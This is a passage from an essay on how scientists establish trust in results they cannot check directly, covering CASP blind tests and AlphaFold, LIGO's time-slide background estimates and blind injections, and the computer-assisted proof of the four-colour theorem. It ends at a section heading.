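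Checking has since become partly automatic. The PDB-REDO project refitted 12,000 archived structures by computer and improved the great majority. People still have to judge some details, especially ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that attach to proteins). *Avoiding pitfalls when modelling ligands in macromolecular crystallography* works through archived entries whose ligands needed reinterpretation and advises crystallographers to question whether the ligand is there at all.

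The archive also keeps a record of failed models. PDBj still has a public entry for one of Chang's models, *Structure of the ABC transporter MSBA in complex with adp-vanadate and lipopolysaccharide* (2005), with a note that the retraction made it obsolete.

### CASP, a contest with hidden answers

Since the 1970s some biologists had been trying to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. They usually tested their programs on proteins whose structures were already known, so it was hard to tell how much the known answers had influenced the programs. In 1994 John Moult and colleagues started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, as a blind test, in which entrants do not know the right answers.

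CASP takes place every two years. Experimenters tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon, and hold back the results. The organisers publish the amino-acid sequences, and teams submit predicted structures before a deadline. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. According to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026), assessors may not compete in the parts they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for about 150 targets.

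The main score for a single protein, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and counts the percentage of amino acids that lie within a given distance of their correct positions. It does this for four distances and takes the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. If 60% are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, the score is 82. The wider distances give partial credit for a roughly correct shape. A protein with two rigid halves joined by a hinge can score badly when both halves are right but the angle between them is wrong, so assessors also use scores that compare the distances between nearby atoms.

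The contest depends on experimenters' goodwill and on money. In a STAT news report that the forum user boboviz (2025) reposted, Moult said that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift to support CASP for about a year. DeepMind is also the contest's most famous competitor, so the gift is a reason to watch who chooses the targets and who scores the predictions. A sponsor would struggle to influence the result in other ways, because the experimental structures come from many unconnected laboratories.

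### AlphaFold 2 and why biologists accepted it

In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. Moult informally regarded a score of around 90 as comparable with experimental results. For the hardest group of proteins, AlphaFold 2's median was 87. Its typical error in the chain's position was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team.

AlphaFold is a neural network that DeepMind trained on structures from the PDB. It compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins in other species, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together. Biologists knew this much, but nobody could trace how millions of learned numbers led to a particular predicted shape.

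The blind test made that less important. DeepMind could not have fitted AlphaFold to the answers, because they were not public, or reported only its successes, because the assessors scored every target. The margin was also too large to be luck. CASP had been running for 26 years by then, so biologists knew how rarely earlier methods had come close.

Evidence soon came from outside the scoring as well. CASP's organisers gave AlphaFold's models to experimenters stuck on seven targets, and four of the groups then solved their structures. In X-ray crystallography, a good model can supply the phases that the experiment doesn't record, and experimenters can check the model against the measured amplitudes.

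The physicist Heiner Linke, who chairs the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, gave further reasons at a 2026 meeting in Lindau. He stressed that DeepMind had published the method so that others could reproduce it, that its training data were public and curated by scientists, and that others could verify its predictions (Mihai, 2026, *AI Is Changing Science, but Nobel Laureates Say Trust Still Comes From*). John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, added that crystallographers have long used conditions that make a protein crystallise without fully understanding why they work.

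AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, so a biologist can use the high-scoring parts of a predicted structure and ignore a loop that scores 40. CASP considers a predicted structure to be of very limited value without reliable estimates of its accuracy.

### Errors in confident regions

AlphaFold's predictions can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In a 2023 study in *Nature Methods*, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 high-quality X-ray maps, which they had calculated without using the archived models so that the maps would not favour those models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the archived models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, and AlphaFold's predictions had 0.56.

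Much of the difference between the predicted and experimental structures came from slight distortions across the whole molecule and from parts of the protein at the wrong angle to each other. Some of this isn't really error, because the same protein can take slightly different shapes in different crystals. But the predictions differed from experiment more than two crystals of the same protein usually differ from each other. About one in ten of the amino acids with confidence scores above 90 was more than 2 Å out of place. An error of that size could easily mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket a few ångströms wide, though it may not matter to someone who wants to know which part of a protein a mutation affects.

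Confidence scores are harder to interpret where two proteins meet. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts AlphaFold's scores for these contacts into probabilities that a prediction meets a set standard of quality. If the conversion works, about 80% of predictions given a probability of 80% should meet that standard, which users can check against structures released later.

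### CASP since AlphaFold

Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly in the 2022 contest. Progress was slower in 2024. Predictions of single proteins had little room left to improve, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold of each target correctly. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise see barely any room for improvement in predicting the path of the main chain.

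The organisers describe predicting the structures of antibodies bound to their targets as a major area of failure. Predictions of how small drug-like molecules bind were often less accurate than experiments. For RNA, deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and both did badly when no similar structure was known. The organisers therefore chose harder categories for the 2026 contest, including immune complexes, membrane proteins and proteins with few known relatives.

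The results were announced at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best structures. Rankings only compare teams, so the winner of a difficult category may still be wrong about many of its targets. Accuracy scores are needed to judge whether anyone has solved the antibody problem.

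### Jumper on future data

At the Lindau meeting, Jumper said that trust in an AI system starts with knowing what was in its training data, what its developers held out, and whether the test resembles the way scientists will use it. He also argued for tests on future data, because developers train a system on past data and scientists then apply it to later problems. CASP is such a test almost by definition, but once its answers are public, developers can train on them.

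General-purpose AI models have made this a practical problem. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 12 AI coding agents to predict the structures from the 2024 contest without using specialised neural networks. The best, based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With database access, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a closely similar known structure, but less than half as high on those with no match.

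The agents took this test two years after the contest, so a good score could partly reflect memory. Ouyang raises the same concern in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* about a benchmark in which recent models beat the best automated entries from early CASP rounds. The older programs had to predict unsolved structures, but the newer models' training data may have included the answers.

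A fairer test uses proteins that nobody had published when training ended. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave AI models the beginnings of protein sequences and asked for the next amino acid. To rule out memorised answers, Tu added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the training cutoff, and excluded any with a close relative among earlier proteins. The latest Claude models could still predict the next amino acid in these proteins. That is good evidence that they had learned general patterns in sequences, though predicting the next amino acid is much easier than predicting a shape.

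It is less obvious how different a new protein must be for a fair test. Jumper said AlphaFold had predicted proteins with "novel folds", overall shapes absent from the archive, about as accurately as other proteins, though critics had expected it to fail on them. CASP's list of remaining weaknesses suggests that having few known relatives is a bigger obstacle than having an unfamiliar shape. A developer who held out proteins with unusual shapes but left the model plenty of related sequences would miss this weakness.

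### What a blind contest cannot certify

A contest measures how often a method succeeds on a set of targets. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92, so half of its scores were lower, and a biologist could not tell from the contest which half a new protein would fall into. The confidence score helps, but Terwilliger's group found that it is sometimes high where the prediction is wrong.

Contests also test a method on far fewer proteins than people later use it for. CASP had 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds, according to PDBj, while the public AlphaFold database holds more than 200 million predictions. Suppose a method always fails on a kind of protein that makes up 1% of all proteins. A contest with 150 randomly chosen targets would have about a 22% chance (0.99¹⁵⁰) of including none of that kind. In the database, the same fault would affect two million predictions.

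CASP's targets are not a random sample either, because they are proteins that some laboratory wanted to study and managed to solve. This favours proteins that form good crystals or show up well under an electron microscope. Many proteins have long stretches that never settle into one shape, so there may be no single correct structure to compare with a prediction. The 2026 contest included some proteins that switch between shapes, and assessors judged predictions of these partly against cruder measurements. CASP also deliberately emphasises difficult targets, so its average scores are a poor guide to how a method performs on an ordinary protein.

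A biologist who relies on a single prediction therefore needs evidence about that protein. For example, if the model places two amino acids in contact, the biologist can change one of them and see whether the protein stops working. *Structural biology data archiving*, a 2018 review, recommends testing experimental structures in the same way, by checking whether a model explains data that its makers did not use.

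## Gravitational waves: trusting a detector that had never seen a confirmed signal

CASP's organisers could score a predicted protein structure because a laboratory had already measured the real one. Physicists searching for gravitational waves had no known answer to check their results against. According to Einstein's theory of general relativity, colliding stars and other violently accelerating masses send out these waves, which slightly stretch space in one direction and squeeze it at right angles. Before 2015, no detector had recorded a signal that the wider field accepted as a gravitational wave.

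### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying these physicists in 1972 and named their problem the "experimenters' regress". His main critic, the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin, sums up the problem in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999): a correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct result.

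With most instruments this circle is easy to escape. A chemist can put a new thermometer in boiling water and see whether it reads 100°C. To test a gravitational-wave detector this way, physicists would have needed a known wave, but they had built the detector to find out whether any detectable waves reached the Earth. Collins (2018) argues in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that repeating the experiment could not settle the matter by itself. Experiments take skill, and scientists usually judge whether one was done properly by its result. If two laboratories disagree, each can say that the other did the experiment badly.

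### Weber's bars

Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, built the first detectors, aluminium cylinders weighing about one and a half tons. A passing wave should make such a bar vibrate, and crystals attached to it would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Heat also makes a bar vibrate constantly, so Weber compared two bars far apart and looked for moments when both signals jumped at once. In 1969 he reported about two dozen coincidences in 81 days between Maryland and a laboratory near Chicago, 1,000 kilometres away, according to APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*. The next year he reported 311 in seven months.

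Weber delayed one bar's record relative to the other to estimate how many coincidences would occur by chance. LIGO physicist Peter Saulson credits him with inventing this method, which the field still uses (*Joe Weber and the “original sin” of gravitational wave detection*, 2014). But the 1969 signals were no stronger than the average noise, as Physics Today noted in 1973, so Weber's case depended entirely on counting coincidences correctly. At first he picked them out by eye from paper charts, without a consistent threshold. The claimed waves were also implausibly strong, because producing them would have used up the galaxy in less than the age of the universe.

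Other groups built bars and found nothing. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported 18 days without a signal at IBM and three months without one at Bell Labs. Weber was claiming several signals a day, so even a month without one was hard to reconcile with his results. He answered that IBM's bar had only a tenth the mass of his smallest working detector and was among the least sensitive in operation.

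In a 1974 letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Richard Garwin of IBM listed problems with Weber's own analysis. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a programming error that matched some jumps in one bar with later jumps in the other and recorded them as simultaneous. In one four-day stretch of data, the error had created nearly all the "real" coincidences.

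A mistake about clock times was even more embarrassing. Weber's group had compared a Maryland bar with Douglass's bar in Rochester. In *Gravitational Radiation Detector Magnetic Tapes from Rochester and Maryland*, Lee and Weber (1974) found 391 coincidences in a week, compared with the 338 they expected by chance. The group had assumed that both records used the same clock time, but one was in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so they had matched jumps four hours apart. A wave travelling at the speed of light would get from one laboratory to the other in a few thousandths of a second.

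Garwin also described how a colleague, James Levine, had shown that selection could produce such an excess from random numbers alone. Levine generated two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried all nine combinations of three thresholds per stream and kept the combination with the most coincidences. The total was 258 more than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations.

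Weber replied that Garwin had never analysed his tapes, that two other laboratories had made larger errors with the same data, and that the corrected tape still showed eight events a day. He never accepted that he was wrong, although nearly everyone else in the field did by 1975.

### Collins against Franklin

Collins does not think that the evidence forced this outcome. According to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter on the episode, Weber criticised all six negative experiments, and his own critics found fault with five of the six. When Collins asked physicists whom they believed and why, they mentioned the size of a laboratory and an experimenter's personality and nationality. In his account, one determined critic, whom he calls Q, turned doubtful negative results into a consensus.

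In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Franklin replies that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim, even though they followed no formal rule. Weber's analysis contained errors, and his critics had exchanged data and programs and checked one another's results. They had tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They had also calibrated their bars by injecting pulses of known energy, which their own method detected and Weber's missed.

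Collins answers that calibration works only if the artificial pulse resembles a gravitational wave. A pulse applied to one end of a bar may not act like a wave passing through all of it, and Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting the test. Collins adds that he never called Weber's critics irrational. The physicists' remarks about personality are weak evidence for his view, because people who mention a rival's reputation may also have scientific reasons for their judgment.

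Franklin better explains why Weber lost, and the clock error is the clearest part of his explanation. Physicists did not need to know what a gravitational wave looks like, or whether any exist, to see that signals recorded four hours apart could not come from the same wave. A method that reports a signal where there cannot be one is unreliable, and physicists can discover this without the circular reasoning Collins describes. Collins's objection is stronger against tests of whether a detector would register a real wave, because those tests need a substitute for the wave.

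### LIGO's two detectors

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two detectors about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam between two four-kilometre arms at right angles and compares the returning light to detect whether one arm has become longer than the other. Virgo, a European detector in Italy, has three-kilometre arms. Saulson points out that no second network exists to check claims based on their data, so he asks for documented blind analyses and open data. Weber provided neither.

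To find merging stars or black holes, a program compares the data with thousands of calculated waveforms, called templates. Short bursts of noise, or "glitches", can also match a template strongly, so the program checks whether the signal has the right shape across different frequencies. It then keeps only signals that match the same template at both detector sites within 15 milliseconds. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, and the other 5 allow for timing errors.

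The teams still need to know how often glitches will pass all these tests by chance. They cannot switch off gravitational waves to record noise alone, as *Data analysis challenges in transient gravitational-wave astronomy* (2012) explains, so they shift one detector's data in time relative to the other's. The shift is longer than a wave takes to travel between the detectors, so any coincidence that then appears must be accidental.

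### A time slide by hand

Suppose that two detectors run for ten seconds, and we give every disturbance a loudness.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Livingston | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both detectors register something only in second 7, with a combined loudness of 9 + 8 = 17. To see whether noise could do this, we move the Livingston row one second to the right, putting its last value at the front. Its 2 now lines up with Hanford's 3, and its 5 with Hanford's 4, so the loudest accidental coincidence is 9. There are nine possible shifts:

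| Shift in seconds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudest coincidence | 9 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 5 |

Ten seconds of data have given us 90 seconds of background, and nothing in it reaches a loudness of 17. Noise therefore seems to produce an event that loud less than about once in 90 seconds, so the chance of one in a ten-second run is roughly 1 in 10 or less. This false alarm probability is a p-value. If the real coincidence had a loudness of only 11, five of the nine shifts would have produced one at least as loud, and we would dismiss it.

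The 14 in the table comes from pairing Hanford's 9 with unrelated noise at Livingston. If the 9 was part of a real wave, that pairing makes the background look worse than it is. Without second 7, the loudest accidental coincidence would be 9. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016) compares keeping such signals in the background with removing them first, and keeping them is the more cautious choice.

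*On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) showed that extra time shifts eventually stop making the background estimate more precise, because each shift reuses the same glitches. A short recording may also miss a rare kind of glitch, but such glitches would seldom coincide. If each site had one a year, two would fall within 15 milliseconds of each other about once in a billion years. A more serious danger is a disturbance that reaches both sites at once, such as a magnetic storm. Shifting the data would separate its traces at the two sites, so the background estimate would not account for it.

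### The checklist and the secret injections

Each site has seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other sensors to guard against shared disturbances. The collaborations also drew up a standard checklist for serious candidates. They check, for example, whether the detectors were working normally, whether any sensor recorded a disturbance, whether the signal overlapped a known type of glitch and whether its strength at each site makes sense. Setting the checks in advance makes it harder for researchers to stop once they see the answer they hoped for.

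A few people were also allowed to insert fake signals by moving the detectors' mirrors, without telling the analysts whether or when they had done so. These "blind injections" were positive controls that tested the analysts as well as the instruments. According to *Gravity's Ghost* (Collins, 2011), physicists argued for 18 months about one of them, the "Equinox Event" of 2007.

The main search for mergers missed another fake signal from the same run because it had automatically discarded data from a period when the ground at Livingston was shaking. The collaborations learned what the injection was before they had checked the discarded data for strong candidates (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010)). They therefore never found out whether that check would have recovered it.

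The best-known injection came on 16 September 2010, when both LIGO detectors registered a signal that looked like two dense objects spiralling together. Its possible directions included the constellation Canis Major, so physicists called it the "Big Dog". *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes the analysis. With only 100 time slides, the team could conclude only that noise would produce such an event less than once in 23 years. They then applied every possible five-second shift to four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of background.

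Five accidental coincidences were at least as loud as the candidate, and all five paired the candidate's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. The team counted them, which gave a false-alarm rate of one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, they divided the 40,000 years by six and reported a rate of about one in 7,000 years. A loud glitch occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the end of the signal, but the signal lasted less than four seconds in the detector's sensitive range, and removing the glitch made no difference. The sensors recorded nothing that could explain the event.

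By March 2011 the collaborations had drafted a paper announcing a discovery. At a meeting in California, the project's leaders opened the "envelope", the record of what they had injected, and told the members that the Big Dog was fake. The analysts had recovered most of its properties correctly. *Gravitational Waves* (2012) attributes some puzzles in the data to slightly outdated software used to make the injection. The published paper reported that the run had detected no gravitational waves.

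### The detection of 2015

On 14 September 2015, a few days after the upgraded LIGO detectors began collecting usable data, a gravitational wave reached Livingston and then, 7 milliseconds later, Hanford. A search for bursts of any shape issued an alert within three minutes, according to *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026). Many members of the collaboration wondered whether it was another fake signal injected as a test, but the leaders confirmed that nobody had injected one.

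The team immediately froze the settings of its main template search, so that nobody could adjust them to favour the event. *GW150914* (2016), named after the date of the signal, describes how they calculated its significance. They had 16 days of usable data from both detectors and shifted one record in steps of a tenth of a second. This allows nearly 14 million shifts of 16 days each, for a total of 608,000 years of background. Nothing in it was as loud as the event. The team had divided the templates into three classes, each of which could give a false alarm, so they divided by three:

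608,000 / 3 ≈ 203,000 years.

The false alarm rate was therefore below one in 203,000 years. Over a 16-day search, that gives a false alarm probability below 2 in 10 million, or a significance above 5.1 standard deviations. A separately written program that estimated the background without time slides gave a much smaller probability, 1.4 in 100 billion. That estimate relied on an extra assumption about how noise spreads across the templates, so the team quoted the larger, more cautious figure. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) used three times as much data and raised the lower limit on the significance to 5.3 standard deviations.

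Abbott and colleagues concluded in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) that two black holes of about 36 and 29 times the Sun's mass had merged some 1.3 billion light years away. At its peak, the gravitational wave changed lengths by one part in 10²¹, or about 1/400 of the width of a proton over a four-kilometre detector arm.

The same search found a weaker candidate on 12 October, with a false alarm probability of 2%. The team did not claim it as a detection, although its waveform also fitted merging black holes and 2% would pass the 5% threshold used in many other fields.

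Collins wrote that within three days he believed the September event was real. As a sociologist, he still does not explain its acceptance by saying it was true, but asks why no mainstream physicist doubted it. One reason is surely that the collaborations had already given public, quantitative answers to the questions that had ruined Weber's case. Collins adds that physicists can now judge a new detector by whether it finds such waves, so the regress no longer troubles them as it did in the 1970s.

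### Confirmation from telescopes

All of this evidence came from LIGO. The first outside confirmation followed on 17 August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo recorded gravitational waves from two neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of exploded stars, spiralling together. About 1.7 seconds after the merger, NASA's Fermi satellite detected a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. The teams calculated that the chance of so close a match by coincidence was about 1 in 20 million.

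Virgo's data narrowed the search area, and within 11 hours astronomers in Chile found a new point of light in a galaxy about 130 million light years away. Over the following days, dozens of observatories watched it fade from blue to red, much as theorists had predicted for the debris of such a merger. Gamma-ray detectors and optical telescopes share almost no likely sources of error with LIGO, so their agreement with it was the same kind of evidence that had persuaded biologists about DNA.

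Light or other signals rarely confirm a gravitational-wave detection. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a catalogue of all detections so far, contains 390 candidates. Its newest batch has no confident match with light or other signals, and all the new events look like pairs of black holes, which may give off no light.

The catalogue also has a much looser standard than the 2015 announcement. It includes any candidate that is at least 50% likely to come from space and that passes a check of the data. This is reasonable because physicists now know that black holes merge often, which makes a faint signal of the right shape more believable than it was in 2015. Geneticists consider the starting odds of a hypothesis for the same reason. The October 2015 candidate has since been added to the catalogue. But some of the 390 candidates are probably noise, and anyone who studies a single weak event has to allow for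 that.

### What an injected signal can test

Injections also make it possible to learn from a search that finds nothing, which could otherwise mean either that mergers are rare or that the detector missed them. After removing the Big Dog, the team added many simulated mergers to the 2010 data by computer and counted how many their search recovered. This let them calculate how common real mergers could be without the search detecting any.

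However, an injection tests only whether a search would find the kind of signal its designers expect. People who plant known cases to test AI systems or peer reviewers face the same limit. LIGO's fake mergers and its templates both come from general relativity, so if the theory had predicted the wrong waveform, the search could have recovered every injection and still missed the real waves. An injection that pushes the mirrors also cannot show that a gravitational wave would move them. Collins raised this objection to calibrating Weber's bars, though LIGO's physicists had a well-tested theory of how a wave affects free-hanging mirrors.

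Searches for bursts of any shape depend less on templates, and one of them detected the 2015 event first. They are less sensitive to weak mergers than template searches because they cannot use the expected waveform to pick a signal out of the noise. To measure their sensitivity, physicists again have to inject signals, and they can inject only shapes that someone has thought of.

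## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: proofs too long to read

LIGO's physicists announced their 2015 signal after calculating that noise would produce a similar one less than once in 203,000 years. Mathematicians traditionally accept no chance of error, but they check proofs line by line, which works only if a proof is short enough to read. In 1976 mathematicians announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, and in 1998 a proof of the Kepler conjecture. Both relied on more calculation than a person could check in a lifetime.

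### Unavoidable and reducible configurations

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours were enough for a map of the counties of England, and asked whether this was true of every map. If four colours are not always enough, there must be a smallest map that needs five, called a minimal counterexample. Mathematicians have tried to prove the theorem by showing that no such map can exist. *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) explains the two ideas they needed.

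A configuration is a small group of neighbouring countries. It is *reducible* if any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to the group, perhaps after swapping some colours outside it. A minimal counterexample can't contain a reducible configuration. If it did, we could remove the group, four-colour the smaller map that remains, and extend the colouring to the group. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible therefore proves the theorem.

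Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, tried this in 1879. He showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours (we can assume that exactly three countries meet at each corner). A country with two or three neighbours is reducible, because a colour is left over for it. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. The countries we can reach from the red neighbour by passing only through red and green ones form a patch. If this patch doesn't include the green neighbour, we can swap red and green throughout it, which frees red for the country in the middle. If it does include the green neighbour, the patch separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can free blue in the same way by swapping blue and yellow.

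For a country with five neighbours, Kempe made two such colour swaps at once. His proof was short and readable, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that it was wrong because the two swaps can interfere with each other.

Mathematicians therefore had to replace the pentagon with larger configurations. In 1904 Paul Wernicke proved that a map whose countries all have at least five sides must contain two adjacent pentagons or a pentagon next to a hexagon. Wilson proves this by "discharging", a method that the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch later developed. He supposes that a map contains neither pair and gives each country with *k* sides a charge of 6 − *k*, so a pentagon has +1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula for maps implies that the total charge is always 12.

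Each pentagon now gives a fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, all of which have at least seven sides. Pentagons and hexagons end up with zero. A heptagon would need six pentagons around it to rise above zero, but two of those six would have to be adjacent, which we have ruled out. An octagon starts at −2 and gains at most 8/5, and larger countries stay even further below zero. No country then has a positive charge, but the total is still 12, which is a contradiction. The map must therefore contain one of the pairs.

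Nobody could show that Wernicke's pairs were reducible, so later mathematicians looked for larger configurations. To test one, they had to consider every way of colouring the ring of countries around it, and the number of colourings grows quickly:

| Countries in the ring | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different colourings | 31 | 274 | 2,461 | 22,144 | 199,291 |

In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a group of four pentagons surrounded by a ring of six regions is reducible. Sixteen of the ring's 31 colourings extend to the group directly, and the other 15 do so after some of Kempe's swaps. A person can check 31 cases, but checking a ring of 14 is practical only with a computer.

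An expert's list of checked configurations could be wrong. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, found that the four-colour theorem would follow if one particular configuration with a ring of 14 was reducible in the simplest sense. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had passed that test. Rumours of a proof were already spreading when Shimamoto had the configuration checked again, and after 26 hours of computation it failed.

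### Appel and Haken's proof

Wolfgang Haken and Kenneth Appel, at the University of Illinois, completed the proof in June 1976. Other researchers had been collecting reducible configurations and hoping to assemble an unavoidable set from them. Appel and Haken began with the unavoidable set and adjusted it to favour configurations that were likely to be reducible. If the computer could not show within a fixed time (90 minutes on one of their machines) that a configuration was reducible, they replaced it with others.

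The final procedure had 487 rules for moving charge. Appel and Haken applied them by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods, while programs they wrote with the graduate student John Koch tested some 2,000 configurations in about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken estimated that checking the output for one difficult configuration by hand would take five years of 40-hour weeks.

Accounts differ on the number of configurations because Appel and Haken kept removing superfluous ones. According to Wilson, their July 1976 preprint had 1,936, and the version published in December 1977 had 1,482. Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* repeats the figure of 1,834, which most likely comes from a stage in between, after they had removed some of the duplicates. Later counts are slightly lower still.

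### Mistakes in the hand-checked part

Many mathematicians worried about the computer, but the part of the proof meant for human readers also had mistakes. Appel's daughter Laurel checked its 700 pages before the announcement and found about 800. Most were typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and the rest took five days to repair. Haken found this reassuring, because a faulty configuration could always be exchanged for a few others. He and Appel thought this effectively gave them thousands of proofs. This is a good reason to expect that any one mistake could be fixed, but readers still could not be sure that none were left.

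The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* let the two authors suggest their own referees. They chose Jean Mayer to check the discharging and Frank Allaire to check the reducibility. Allaire had better methods than theirs for testing configurations and had expected to finish his own proof within months. As a disappointed rival, he had both the skill and the motive to find a fatal error, which made him a credible referee even though choosing one's own referees would normally look suspicious.

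The published proof was still hard to read. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, quotes Appel and Haken's 1986 description of it: 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. They admitted that few mathematicians had read it in detail. The most thorough outside check Thomas knew of was by Ulrich Schmidt, a German student who covered about 40% of the discharging part in the year allowed for a master's thesis. Schmidt found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to correct, and rumours spread that the proof had failed.

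Appel recalled that the audience at an early Berkeley talk split by age. People over 40 could not believe a proof by computer, while the younger ones could not believe a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group had the better case, because another programmer could repeat the computer's work with a different program, but nobody had repeated all the work done by hand. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, finds it odd that most critics worried only about the code.

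### Tymoczko's argument that the proof was an experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable (a person can read and check it) and formalisable (someone could in principle write it out in formal logic). Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalisable, but no one could check its calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians believe those calculations because they trust computers, and that trust rests on experience with physical machines. Tymoczko concluded that the proof contains an experiment, and that mathematicians therefore know the theorem the way physicists know a measured result.

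Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" to mean both checking every step and taking in the argument as a whole. The difference matters because a reader who has checked none of the configurations can still understand why an unavoidable set of reducible ones would prove the theorem.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. He argued that a proof only one brilliant mathematician can follow is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and the same should hold if only a computer can follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the calculations were partly empirical but denied that this was new, because anyone who does a long sum on paper also relies on past experience that people usually add correctly.

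Teller is right that using a computer doesn't change what a proof is. But a mathematician deciding whether to use the theorem needs to know whether this proof is correct, and Tymoczko is right that the evidence for that was partly empirical. Detlefsen and Luker's reply is stronger than Teller's because it addresses that evidence too. Mathematicians also relied on experience, in this case with careful readers, when they wrongly accepted Kempe's proof. If checking by readers and checking by computer can both fail, mathematicians have to ask which fails less often and how to find out.

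### The complaint that the proof explains nothing

Other critics would have been dissatisfied even if the computer had made no errors. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof gave no reason why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations should exist. Cohen and Miller (1987), in *On the Four Color Problem*, wrote that a decent proof should at least explain why a result is true, whereas this one listed many possibilities, each failing for its own reason. Calude (2001), in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time*, quotes the Fields medallist Pierre Deligne: "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear."

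One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that first-rate mathematicians would no longer work on the problem, since they could not be the first to solve it, so a proper proof might never come.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, argued in a 1994 essay that the controversy had little to do with doubt that the theorem was true or the proof correct. He thought it showed that mathematicians want to understand a result as well as know that it holds. He added that in practice they become confident in a theorem by discussing and reusing its ideas as a community, and seldom by checking formal arguments.

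Thurston's interpretation fits Stewart well but understates how much real doubt there was. Eleven years after the announcement, Cohen and Miller wrote that "nobody knows whether four colors are sufficient". Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* recounts that the *New York Times* at first refused to report the result because earlier proofs had all been false. A better check could remove this doubt, but explaining the theorem would take a new idea.

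### A second proof with 633 configurations

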